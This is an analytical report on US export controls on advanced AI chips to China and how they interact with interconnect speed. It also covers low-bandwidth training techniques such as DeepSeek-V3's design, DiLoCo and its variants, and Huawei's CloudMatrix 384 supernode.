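"Notice" means that an exporter can use the Notified Advanced Computing licence exception. The exporter informs BIS before shipping to China, and BIS has 25 days to review the sale and can refuse the exception. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), BIS kept this procedure for China in April 2024 but removed the notice requirement for many other destinations.

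Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits in this table. Its TPP is about 2,370 and its die measures 814 mm², so its density is 2,370 / 814 = 2.9. This puts it in the second row, just below the density limit of 3.2. Its TPP is also only about 1% below 2,400, where the density limit drops to 1.6. At a TPP of 2,400, the chip would have needed more than 1,500 mm² of silicon to stay outside the rule.

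| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink, total | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Licence |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Licence |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Outside | Outside |

The density limit means that replacing a fast chip with many slower ones takes much more silicon. At a density just under 3.2, matching one H100 takes at least 4,940 mm² of advanced silicon, about six times the H100's own 814 mm². With H20s it takes about 5,450 mm², because the H20 has as large a die as the H100 but only 15% of its speed. With chips that have a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800, it takes at least 12 times the H100's silicon.

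But the H20 has links as fast as the H100's. It has about 6.1 GB/s of NVLink for each teraFLOP/s of peak speed, compared with 0.9 for the H100 and 0.4 for the H800. If H20s sustain the same share of their peak speed as H100s do, a tensor group of eight H20s has a forward-pass communication ratio of about 0.03 in the worked example, compared with 0.17 for eight H100s.

A developer would need about 53 H20s to replace eight H100s with a single tensor group. Each H20 would need about 505 GB/s in each direction to keep the same ratio of communication time to computing time. The H20 has 450 GB/s, but Nvidia sold it in servers of eight, so a developer would more likely keep tensor groups at eight and use the additional chips to run more replicas of the model. The 2022 rule had allowed fast chips with slower links. The 2023 rule allowed slow chips with fast links, which are better suited to replacing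 a few fast chips with many slower ones.

### Chips too small for the density rule

The density rule doesn't apply below a TPP of 1,600. About ten chips just under that figure have the same total TPP as an H100. At the H100's density, each needs a die of only 82 mm², so together they use no more silicon than the H100. But the buyer still has to pay for ten packages, ten sets of memory and many more links. Nvidia's L2, a card for running finished models, had a TPP of about 1,540 and a density of about 5.3. A slightly faster version would have required notice.

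Gaming cards have a higher limit because BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, at any density, as long as their TPP is below 4,800. A card just under that limit is twice as fast as an H20. But Nvidia's recent gaming cards have no NVLink or HBM, so they are poorly suited to methods that split each layer between chips.

A Chinese company could also design small chips itself and have a foreign foundry make them, but the rules for this are much stricter. They presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the foundry can show otherwise. National Law Review (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS removed two ways of overcoming this presumption for designers based in China and many other countries. BIS must now generally have approved or authorised the designer. The exemption for small chips is therefore more useful to Nvidia than to a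 Chinese designer who wants to use TSMC.

### Switches, cables and network cards

The controls on AI chips don't cover the network equipment that links the chips. When a commenter asked about routers and switches, BIS replied that it had not intended the October 2022 controls to apply to telecommunications equipment. It would not classify a switch as a computer, so the entry for computers containing AI chips would not apply even to a switch that reached its performance thresholds. Some switches may still fall under the separate category for encryption.

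American network equipment can still need a licence because of how it will be used. Section 744.23 of the export regulations requires one for items that an exporter knows will be used to develop, produce, operate, install or maintain a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 teraFLOP/s) of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square with a 3-metre ceiling.

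A large cluster of weak chips can meet this definition. By Nvidia's published 32-bit peaks, reaching the 200-petaflop threshold takes about 3,000 H100s or 4,500 H20s. A cluster of 67,000 H20s, enough to match 10,000 H100s, exceeds it about 15 times over. The rule also covers many items made outside the United States with American technology, so a seller cannot always avoid it by shipping from a foreign factory.

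Commenters asked BIS how far this extends to network equipment. One asked about the office network of a company that makes supercomputers. BIS agreed that such equipment is outside the rule if nobody uses it to develop, produce, operate or maintain the supercomputer, but told exporters to check how the office network relates to those activities. Another commenter suggested that network devices merely present in a facility should need no licence. BIS answered that it takes "an expansive view" of the items involved in development and production. On this reasoning, the rule covers a switch that connects the accelerators, because the cluster cannot operate without it.

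BIS also explained that a typical supercomputer has thousands of cores in one location, working in parallel over a fast interconnect such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. Computers connected over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition. A developer who splits a run between distant sites might therefore avoid the definition if no single site reaches the threshold.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and later upgrade the machine with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it does not expect sellers to get a statement from every computer user in China. Sellers must assess the information that reaches them in the normal course of business.

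The Entity List is simpler to apply because it names organisations. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry, often everything subject to US export rules, including network cards. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. For some listed organisations connected with supercomputing, the requirement also covers foreign-made products that depend on American technology. BIS added 28 such entries in or before October 2022 and said a year later that it would keep adding them.

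### The H20 letter and the H200 policy

In April 2025 the US government made link speed a criterion again, but only in a letter to one company, Nvidia. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a supercomputer in China. The published thresholds did not change, and the H20 still falls outside them.

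The regulations allow BIS to impose such requirements by informing a company directly. A letter is faster than a new rule and needs no public threshold, but it binds only the companies that receive it. Nvidia did not disclose numbers for the limits, but based on the H20's specifications they would be about 4,000 GB/s for memory and 900 GB/s for NVLink. The regulations do not list these figures, although other companies might receive letters of their own.

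In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on some much faster chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS had previously reviewed applications for controlled chips under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless the applicant gave a strong reason. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify for the new review, but Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits.

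The policy sets no limit on links between chips. Applicants must state the chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chip doesn't exceed the stated figure. BIS counts the total bandwidth in both directions over all inputs and outputs, including the connection to the server but excluding links to other chips in the same package. Applicants must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, so BIS would notice a version with faster links.

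The definitions may leave a gap. If a chip reads remote memory over an interconnect and the applicant counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, the traffic doesn't count towards the memory bandwidth limit. A designer could therefore move some memory bandwidth into a category that has no limit. BIS would still see the figure and could refuse the licence.

The combined TPP of a product that an applicant exports to China also may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product it has shipped to customers in the United States. Because the limit counts total performance, a buyer cannot get around it by ordering more units. Applicants must also show that the exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.

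The policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it took effect, and a chip with no American sales would have an export limit of zero. A new chip made specially for China, as the H800 and H20 were, could not qualify. If BIS grants licences for the H200, buyers have less reason to use fan-out.

The new review policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement covers such subsidiaries wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

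### Rented chips and linked data centres

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand for restricted chips then rose in Southeast Asia, where operators built data centres to serve customers in China.

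A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added section 744.24, which requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to certain data centres outside the United States. The requirement applies if the exporter knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

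BIS counts the computing power at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that these are separate sites whose network lets them operate as a single pool of computing power. The link may be physical or digital. Splitting a cluster between two buildings or two countries is realistic, because data-parallel training tolerates slow links between sites, but it does not keep the cluster below the threshold if the sites share their work. BIS has moved away here from its supercomputer definition, which leaves out computers connected over the internet.

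National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40% utilisation, it would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in three months and need more than a year to complete 10²⁵. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 and BIS has since rescinded, would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

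It is less clear whether slower chips count towards the 12 million. The licence requirement applies only to items in the AI-chip entry (except memory sold separately), the matching computer entry and related categories. An H20 is outside those entries, so an exporter could supply an H20-only data centre without a licence under this section, even if it had the roughly 5,060 chips needed to reach 12 million TPP.

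The count is less clear for data centres that mix advanced chips with slower ones such as H20s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the sum of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, which suggests that H20s do not count. National Law Review describes it as the sum across all the chips in a group. If an operator rents 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s to Chinese companies, the H100s alone come to 11.1 million TPP, below the threshold, but adding the H20s brings the total to 13.5 million, above it. On WilmerHale's description, fan-out with chips below the control limits is not counted.

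An exporter must also ask about its customer's customers. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. Data centre operators may also need a licence if they change how they use chips already on site. Those already providing computing power above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain one. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the company files a report.

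BIS also reinterpreted an older rule, section 744.23, which since 2023 has required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now states that the rule has always covered chips for data centres abroad where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. This test has no 12 million minimum, and BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

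The legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed new authority. Congress has not passed that bill.

The rule also now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier files monthly reports. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. BIS sees a higher risk in the first five countries that chips will be diverted to prohibited users.

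### What the rules restrict today

The table shows how US export controls applied to a developer based in China in December 2026. It includes the control on HBM that BIS introduced in December 2024, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes.

| What the developer wants | US rule | Limit on links? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No |
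| H200-class chips from the United States: TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Licence, with case-by-case review and a limit on quantity | No, but the exporter must declare link speed and have it tested |
| Data-centre chips in the middle range of TPP and density | Notice to BIS, which can refuse the exception | No |
| H20, or another Nvidia chip with equal memory or link bandwidth | Licence, under the April 2025 letter | Yes, but BIS has published no figure |
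| Data-centre chips below the TPP and density limits | No licence under the AI-chip entry | No |
| HBM sold separately | Licence | No |
| Switches, network cards and cables | No AI-specific control, but a licence for supercomputers and for many Entity List companies | Only for specialised linking equipment above 2 GB/s per link |
| American parts for a supercomputer in China | Licence if the exporter knows of the use | No |
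| Rented computing power outside the United States | Licence for the supplier or operator above 12 million TPP, or if one Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre | No, but linked sites count together |
| Its own advanced chips from a foreign foundry | Licence, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer | No |

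## Training methods for slow links

A developer with slow links can redesign the model and the training software so that less data has to cross them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2024 for DeepSeek-V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s, the export version of the H100 with reduced NVLink bandwidth. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* which parts of the design they chose because of the hardware. They all work for DeepSeek, so the measurements are the company's own.

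The model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Training took about 250 billion operations per token, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for all 14.8 trillion tokens. The cluster processed 273 billion tokens a day. At that rate the run would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) gives a similar figure of 2.788 million.

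NVLink on the H800 is rated at 200 GB/s each way, and DeepSeek got about 160 in practice. Each server holds eight H800s and eight 400-gigabit network cards, one per chip. Each card is rated at 50 GB/s each way and carries about 40 in practice. Data therefore moves about four times as fast inside a server as between servers, and DeepSeek designed the model around that ratio.

### How DeepSeek reduced the traffic

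DeepSeek did not use tensor parallelism in training. The model's layers are 7,168 wide, and by the formula for tensor groups, splitting each layer over eight H800s would make communication take roughly 65% as long as computation in the forward pass, compared with about 29% on H100s. Little of that communication could overlap with computation. A mixture-of-experts model can do without tensor parallelism more easily than a dense one, since the experts hold most of the weights and are already on different chips.

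The remaining traffic is between tokens and experts. In the layout that Zhao and colleagues describe, eight servers share the 256 experts of a layer, with 32 experts on each server and four on each chip. The router picks eight of these experts for each token, and every token also goes to one shared expert. If the eight experts are all on different servers, the sending chip's network card has to send the token eight times.

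DeepSeek reduced this number in two ways. A chip sends only one copy of a token to each server that holds any of its chosen experts, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips there. The router also picks experts from at most four servers per token. Eight experts picked at random would be spread over 5.3 servers on average, so sending single copies would save about a third of the traffic, and the four-server limit would save at least a quarter of the rest. However, the limit means that a token cannot always go to the experts that suit it best.

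DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the outgoing traffic, but returned the results as 16-bit numbers because they needed more accuracy. It also did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit form. Because an 8-bit number covers only a small range, the software stored a separate scale for every 128 activations and for every 128 × 128 block of weights. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion weights, accuracy stayed within 0.25% of training with 16-bit numbers.

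The table shows how these changes add up for one token in one layer. The values follow from the model's dimensions and a card speed of 40 GB/s, assuming all the chosen experts are on other servers.

| Design | Data sent and returned | Time on the network card |
|---|---|---|
| Eight copies, 16-bit numbers both ways | 229 kB | 5.7 microseconds |
| Eight copies, 8-bit out and 16-bit back | 172 kB | 4.3 microseconds |
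| One copy per server, 5.3 servers on average | 114 kB | 2.8 microseconds |
| One copy per server, at most four servers | 86 kB | 2.2 microseconds |

At the run's average speed, the forward pass takes about 3.5 microseconds of computation per token per layer. The design in the first row would have left the chips waiting for the network even if communication and computation overlapped perfectly, while the data transfers in the last row's design can finish within that time.

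Communication still has to overlap with computation, because otherwise each training step would take about 40% longer. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule for this, DualPipe, pairs two microbatches on each chip, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. While the chip computes attention or runs the experts for one, the network carries tokens for the other. DualPipe feeds microbatches into the pipeline from both ends, so each chip has to store two sets of weights. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, later work showed that the second direction is unnecessary and that half of the arrangement achieves the same overlap.

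DeepSeek also tried to compress the returning results with LogFMT, a format it designed that stores the logarithm of each number. In tests on dense models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version trained more accurately than standard 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version came close to 16-bit results. But the H800 computes logarithms slowly, and converting the numbers could have added 50% to 100% to the time of each exchange, so DeepSeek left LogFMT out.

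### The multi-plane network

Most large clusters connect their servers through a tree of switches. With 64-port switches, a two-layer tree reaches 2,048 chips, and a larger cluster needs a third layer, which adds cost and delay. DeepSeek instead built eight separate two-layer networks, called planes. The first chip in every server connects to the first plane, the second chip to the second, and so on. Eight planes can connect 16,384 chips without a third layer. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a three-layer tree.

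The planes saved money and had almost no effect on training speed. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with the planes and 272.5 billion when DeepSeek rewired it as a single network. But data moving between planes has to pass through a second chip or card in the same server, which adds delay.

DeepSeek did not need the planes to avoid a third layer, because a single two-layer tree can already connect its 2,048 chips. Zhao and colleagues write that they deployed just over two thousand GPUs "due to policy and regulatory constraints". A developer who replaces fast chips with many slow ones would benefit more from the planes, since the number of connections grows with the number of chips.

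### What the savings cost

Nvidia's H800 GPU has 132 small processors called streaming multiprocessors. During training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of them, or 15%, to communication, which left fewer for the model's own calculations. These processors prepared messages for the network card, copied data between buffers, forwarded tokens over NVLink, added up results and converted number formats.

Training speed was still good. Each chip sustained 432 teraFLOP/s by the usual count, or 43.7% of its 16-bit peak. Leaving out the half of the attention calculation that a language model doesn't need lowers the figures to 385 teraFLOP/s and 38.9%. Nvidia reached 41% when training Nemotron-4 340B on H100s with full-speed links. Each step processed about 63 million tokens in 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when the pipeline left chips idle.

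However, the 43.7% overstates how efficiently the design used the chips. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is twice as high, and utilisation would be about 22% of that peak. Some of the speed therefore came from using shorter numbers. One cannot tell from these figures how close the run came to what the same software would achieve on H100s, and DeepSeek has not published that comparison.

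The hardware changes that Zhao and colleagues ask for mostly concern communication:

- a single network adapter that reaches chips both inside and outside the server, so that software no longer has to manage two networks of different speeds
- a separate processor for network traffic, which would free the 20 multiprocessors for arithmetic
- switches that copy one token to several chips and add up the results on the way back
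- hardware that compresses and decompresses numbers as they enter and leave the network
- guarantees that data arrives in the right order, so that the sender doesn't have to pause and check
- more precise addition of 8-bit products, because the H800 keeps only 13 fraction bits when it adds them

They mention Unified Bus, Huawei's link technology, as a new attempt to merge the two networks.

### What the H800 run says about slower chips

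DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that a developer can train a strong model on chips with reduced NVLink. But NVLink was probably not the slowest part of the system. Even if every copy of a token had to cross NVLink, the transfers would take about 1.1 microseconds per layer at 160 GB/s, half the time the network card needs. The export rule did not restrict the network cards, which ran at full speed. Restoring NVLink to 900 GB/s would have allowed DeepSeek to consider tensor parallelism, but the same network cards would still have limited the speed of token transfers.

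DeepSeek's run provides much less evidence about slow chips, because the H800 computes as fast as an H100 except in 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. A chip with a quarter of the speed would take about 14 microseconds to do the arithmetic for each token in each layer, so a 40 GB/s network card could carry even the unreduced traffic in time. Four times as many chips would need four times as many cards, but each card could be a quarter as fast and DeepSeek's design would still work. The harder problems would be keeping about 8,200 chips busy at the same time and fitting the model into their memory.

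Slow links are a bigger problem when a developer runs the finished model, because each chip then processes only a few tokens at a time. Zhao and colleagues calculate the maximum speed when each chip handles 32 tokens at once. With 400-gigabit network cards, the two exchanges in a layer take 121 microseconds, and the model can produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB/s each way, the limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical and leave out many delays. Generation speed also matters for training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate large numbers of sample answers, and slow generation delays the whole process.

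DeepSeek had worked with weak links before the export controls forced it to. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that the company designed in 2021 to save money. It used A100s that plug into standard PCIe slots, and every eight chips shared one 200-gigabit network card, or about 3 GB/s per chip. The cluster cost half as much as one built from Nvidia's own servers and delivered about 80% of the performance. Nvidia's communication library ran poorly on it, so DeepSeek wrote its own, which added up gradients on the servers' main processors. DeepSeek's library reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for Nvidia's. When large language models arrived, the company added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips. Training of a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights then kept 93% of perfect scaling when DeepSeek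 went from 40 to 320 chips, but only 76% at 640.

### Exchanging updates less often

DeepSeek reduced the size of each exchange. Another approach is to make exchanges rarer than the one per batch that ordinary data parallelism needs. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting groups of chips train separately for hundreds of batches before they combine their work. The authors are at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for distributed low-communication training. The method works as follows:

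1. All M groups start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the text, using AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference records how far, and in which direction, its copy has moved.
4. The groups average these differences: **Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)**, where θₘ is the new copy of group m.
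5. An outer optimiser applies Δ to the old weights θ, and every group continues from the result.

If the outer optimiser only subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of all the copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds and greatly improves the result. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo with eight groups performed as well as training with an exchange at every step, while communicating 500 times less.

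Suppose eight groups train a model with 10 billion weights, each step takes 10 seconds, and each group has a 1-gigabit-per-second line, which carries 0.125 GB/s each way. Each update takes up 20 GB as 16-bit numbers. In a ring all-reduce, each group sends 1.75 times that, or 35 GB, which takes 280 seconds. With an exchange after every step, the chips would compute for 10 seconds and then wait for 280, so they would be busy 3% of the time. With 500 local steps between exchanges, they would compute for 5,000 seconds before each 280-second wait and be busy 95% of the time. Over 100,000 steps, each group would send 7 terabytes, compared with 3,500 terabytes if it exchanged updates after every step.

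The benefit is much smaller within one cluster. A single 50 GB/s network card would finish the same exchange in 0.7 seconds, and part of that could overlap with the backward pass. DiLoCo is therefore most useful when the groups are in different places.

The original method sends the whole model at once, so it needs a fast line briefly and leaves it unused between exchanges. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The groups keep training during each transfer and accept the combined fragment a few steps late, which hardly affects quality if the delay is short. In the example, each of ten fragments would take 28 seconds to send, with one transfer every 50 steps. If the groups can accept each result three steps late, they never have to stop training.

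All groups still have to reach each exchange together, so faster groups must wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, removes this requirement. A central program running on ordinary processors stores the shared model and collects fragments from the groups. It can continue as soon as one group has reported, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text since the last exchange. A group that fails or falls behind misses some rounds and later picks up the current weights.

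Google's experiments used 24 fragments and exchanged each one every 24 steps, or one fragment per step. This cuts total traffic by a factor of 24, a much smaller reduction than with 500 local steps. Google still reports that the method needs about 100 times less bandwidth than data parallelism, probably because each transfer can take up to two steps without holding up training.

The method was designed mainly to cope with failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, a chip fails every 26 seconds on average. Ordinary data parallelism that can drop and re-add chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% when the chips were split into eight separate groups. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 88% and 98%. Google used on the order of a thousand physical chips, so the results at larger scales depend on how well the simulation matches real failures.

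### The effect on model quality

While groups train separately, their copies drift apart, and the average can be worse than a model trained as one. The Google team found that the differences computed by different groups are almost at right angles to one another. Averaging M of them therefore gives a result shorter than each by a factor of about √M, which is 35% of the original length with eight groups and 9% with 128. The outer optimiser therefore needs new settings whenever the number of groups changes. To solve this, Google averages the lengths and directions separately, so that the combined update keeps its normal length.

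*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested low-communication methods on small models, with up to 128 groups and 30 local steps. All the methods became worse relative to ordinary data parallelism as the number of groups grew. With 128 groups, DiLoCo's loss (the error in predicting the next word) was 16.5% higher than data parallelism's. The paper proposes a variant called IsoLoCo, which evens out the strength of the combined update in different directions. Its loss was 0.9% lower than DiLoCo's with one group and 5.8% lower with 128, but the latter was still about 10% above data parallelism's.

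| Test | Weights | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Compared with data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* | 178 million | 128 | 30 | Loss 16.5% higher |
| IsoLoCo in the same work | 178 million | 128 | 30 | Loss about 10% higher |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 1 trillion tokens | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | 69.8 instead of 70.1 on text benchmarks |
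| The same work, 141 billion tokens | 9 billion | 8 | 24 | About equal on benchmarks |

The results differ partly because Google used only eight groups and much larger models. The teams also disagree about the remedy. Google found that the merging technique behind IsoLoCo did worse than simple averaging. It suggests that such techniques suit models that have trained separately for a long time, whereas its own groups exchange a fragment at almost every step.

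Larger models seem to tolerate the method better, which would help because the largest runs have the most to gain from lower traffic. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo's performance improves predictably with the size of the model, the batch and the training text. The Google team, which includes several people who worked on that paper, confirms the finding. But Acker and colleagues (2025), whose work the Google team discusses, found that their version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism and that later fine-tuning did not close the gap.

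Benchmarks are also too coarse to reveal a small drop in quality. After Google fine-tuned its 5-billion-weight models, the DiLoCo version scored 18.6 on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary version. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it scored 35.4, compared with 23.8. Differences this large in both directions suggest that chance considerably affects the scores. Comparing loss directly, as in the study with 128 groups, is a more sensitive test.

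### Distant sites and mixed chips

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over lines of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A single network card in DeepSeek's cluster is 80 to 200 times as fast. Sending all the weights once as 16-bit numbers over such a line would take 38 to 96 seconds, so exchanging them at every training step would be impractical. Sending one of 24 equal fragments takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, which fits within a few steps.

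In 2026, Lidin and colleagues trained a larger model, Covenant-72B, over the internet. It has 72 billion weights, and the participants who contributed computing power did not have to trust one another. Both models are still far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

These runs weaken one of ChinaTalk's arguments against linking many slower chips, that spreading them across scattered sites is a handicap. If each site has enough chips to hold the whole model, a developer can train one model across the sites over ordinary long-distance lines, at least for models of this size.

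Separate groups of chips can also join and leave during a run. Google tested this with a model of 2 billion weights, adding chips for half of the total computation. With DiLoCo, doubling the number of chips for that half cut the training time by 25%, and quadrupling it cut the time by 38%. With ordinary data parallelism, doubling the chips made the run 2% longer, because bringing in new chips and exchanging gradients over long distances took time, and quadrupling them cut the time by only 20%. The DiLoCo figures match what one would expect if the added chips lost no time, so they are best read as an upper limit.

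The same design allows a developer to mix different kinds of chips. Google trained a 2-billion-weight model with four groups on one type of its TPU accelerators and four on another. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and Google added another 10% of random variation. When all eight groups had to wait for one another, they did useful work 84% of the time. When the central program continued after the first report, they worked all the time, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short extra wait, they still worked all the time and the score recovered to 37.0.

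An 18% gap is small compared with the differences between the chips available in China. An H800 has 6.7 times the peak speed of an H20. But only the groups have to match in speed, and a developer can match them by giving each group a different number of chips. For example, 300 H800s have about the same peak speed as 2,000 H20s. Google similarly adjusted the number of chips per group to allow for differences in memory.

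### Links inside a group

DiLoCo does not reduce the traffic inside a group. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* assumes that the chips in a group ideally sit in one place and have fast connections. A local step is a complete training step, so it includes all the exchanges that tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism require. The chips cannot postpone these exchanges for 500 steps because they need them to finish each step.

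The group also has to be large enough to hold the model. Training with AdamW commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weights, gradients and optimiser state. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would therefore need 10.7 terabytes, or the memory of at least 134 H800s, before counting activations. DiLoCo groups cannot split one copy between them over a slow link, as replicas in ordinary data parallelism can, so eight groups need eight full copies, or 86 terabytes. This increases a Chinese developer's need for high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce.

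Slower chips make it harder to choose a group size. A developer needs about 1,700 H20s, all with fast connections to one another, to match the speed of a group of 256 H100s. Smaller groups are easier to connect, but the developer then needs more of them, and model quality falls as the number of groups grows.

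## Huawei's supernodes and how they link hundreds of weaker chips

Weaker chips need to work in larger groups with fast links, but NVLink joins only eight accelerators in Nvidia's H100 and H20 servers. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips with the supernode, a scale-up network that joins hundreds or thousands of accelerators across many racks, so that far more than eight can share the work of one layer. Huawei calls the product SuperPoD and describes it as one logical machine made of many physical ones.

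The best-documented example is CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei also sells it as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which entered service in March 2025, according to *Huawei announces new Ascend chips, to power world's most powerful clusters* (The Digital Insider, 2025).

### The network inside CloudMatrix 384

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei employees, is the main technical description of the machine. The machine fills 16 racks. Twelve hold the accelerators, with four servers per rack and eight 910Cs per server. The other four hold only switches. Each server also has four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors, which use the same network.

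Huawei calls this network Unified Bus, or UnifiedBus. It has two levels of switches, and it works as follows:

1. Each 910C has two dies, and each die has seven links, one to each of seven switch chips on the server's own board.
2. Each of these seven switch chips belongs to a separate plane of the network. It has 16 links out of the server, one to each of the 16 second-level switches in its plane.
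3. The second-level switches sit in the four switch racks. Each has 48 ports, one for every server in the machine.

A message to another server passes through three switches: one on the sender's board, one in a switch rack and one on the receiver's board. Each board switch serves 16 dies and has 16 links out of the server, so all 384 chips can send data to other servers at full speed at the same time. In Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs, full speed isn't guaranteed for traffic between buildings.

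The number of switch ports also limits the machine to 48 servers with eight chips each, or 384 chips in total. A larger group needs switches with more ports or a third level of switches, which would add delay.

Copper cables cannot carry such fast signals over the distance between the racks, so Huawei uses optical links. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares the design to Nvidia's "Ranger", a 2022 plan to link 256 H100s through two levels of switches. Nvidia never put Ranger into production because the optical parts made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 instead keeps its 72 chips in one rack, where copper is enough. Huawei accepted the drawbacks of optics because its chips are weaker and it needs more of them in a group.

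Unified Bus also gives all the memory in the machine a single set of addresses, so a chip can read another chip's HBM directly, much as it reads its own. Over InfiniBand or Ethernet, this takes longer because the other machine first has to prepare the memory for outside access and send the memory's details.

### Link speeds on paper and in tests

Published figures for the 910C's links range from 150 to 784 GB/s, mostly because they count different things.

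| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 784 GB/s | One chip, both directions, the way Nvidia quotes NVLink |
| 392 GB/s | One chip, one direction |
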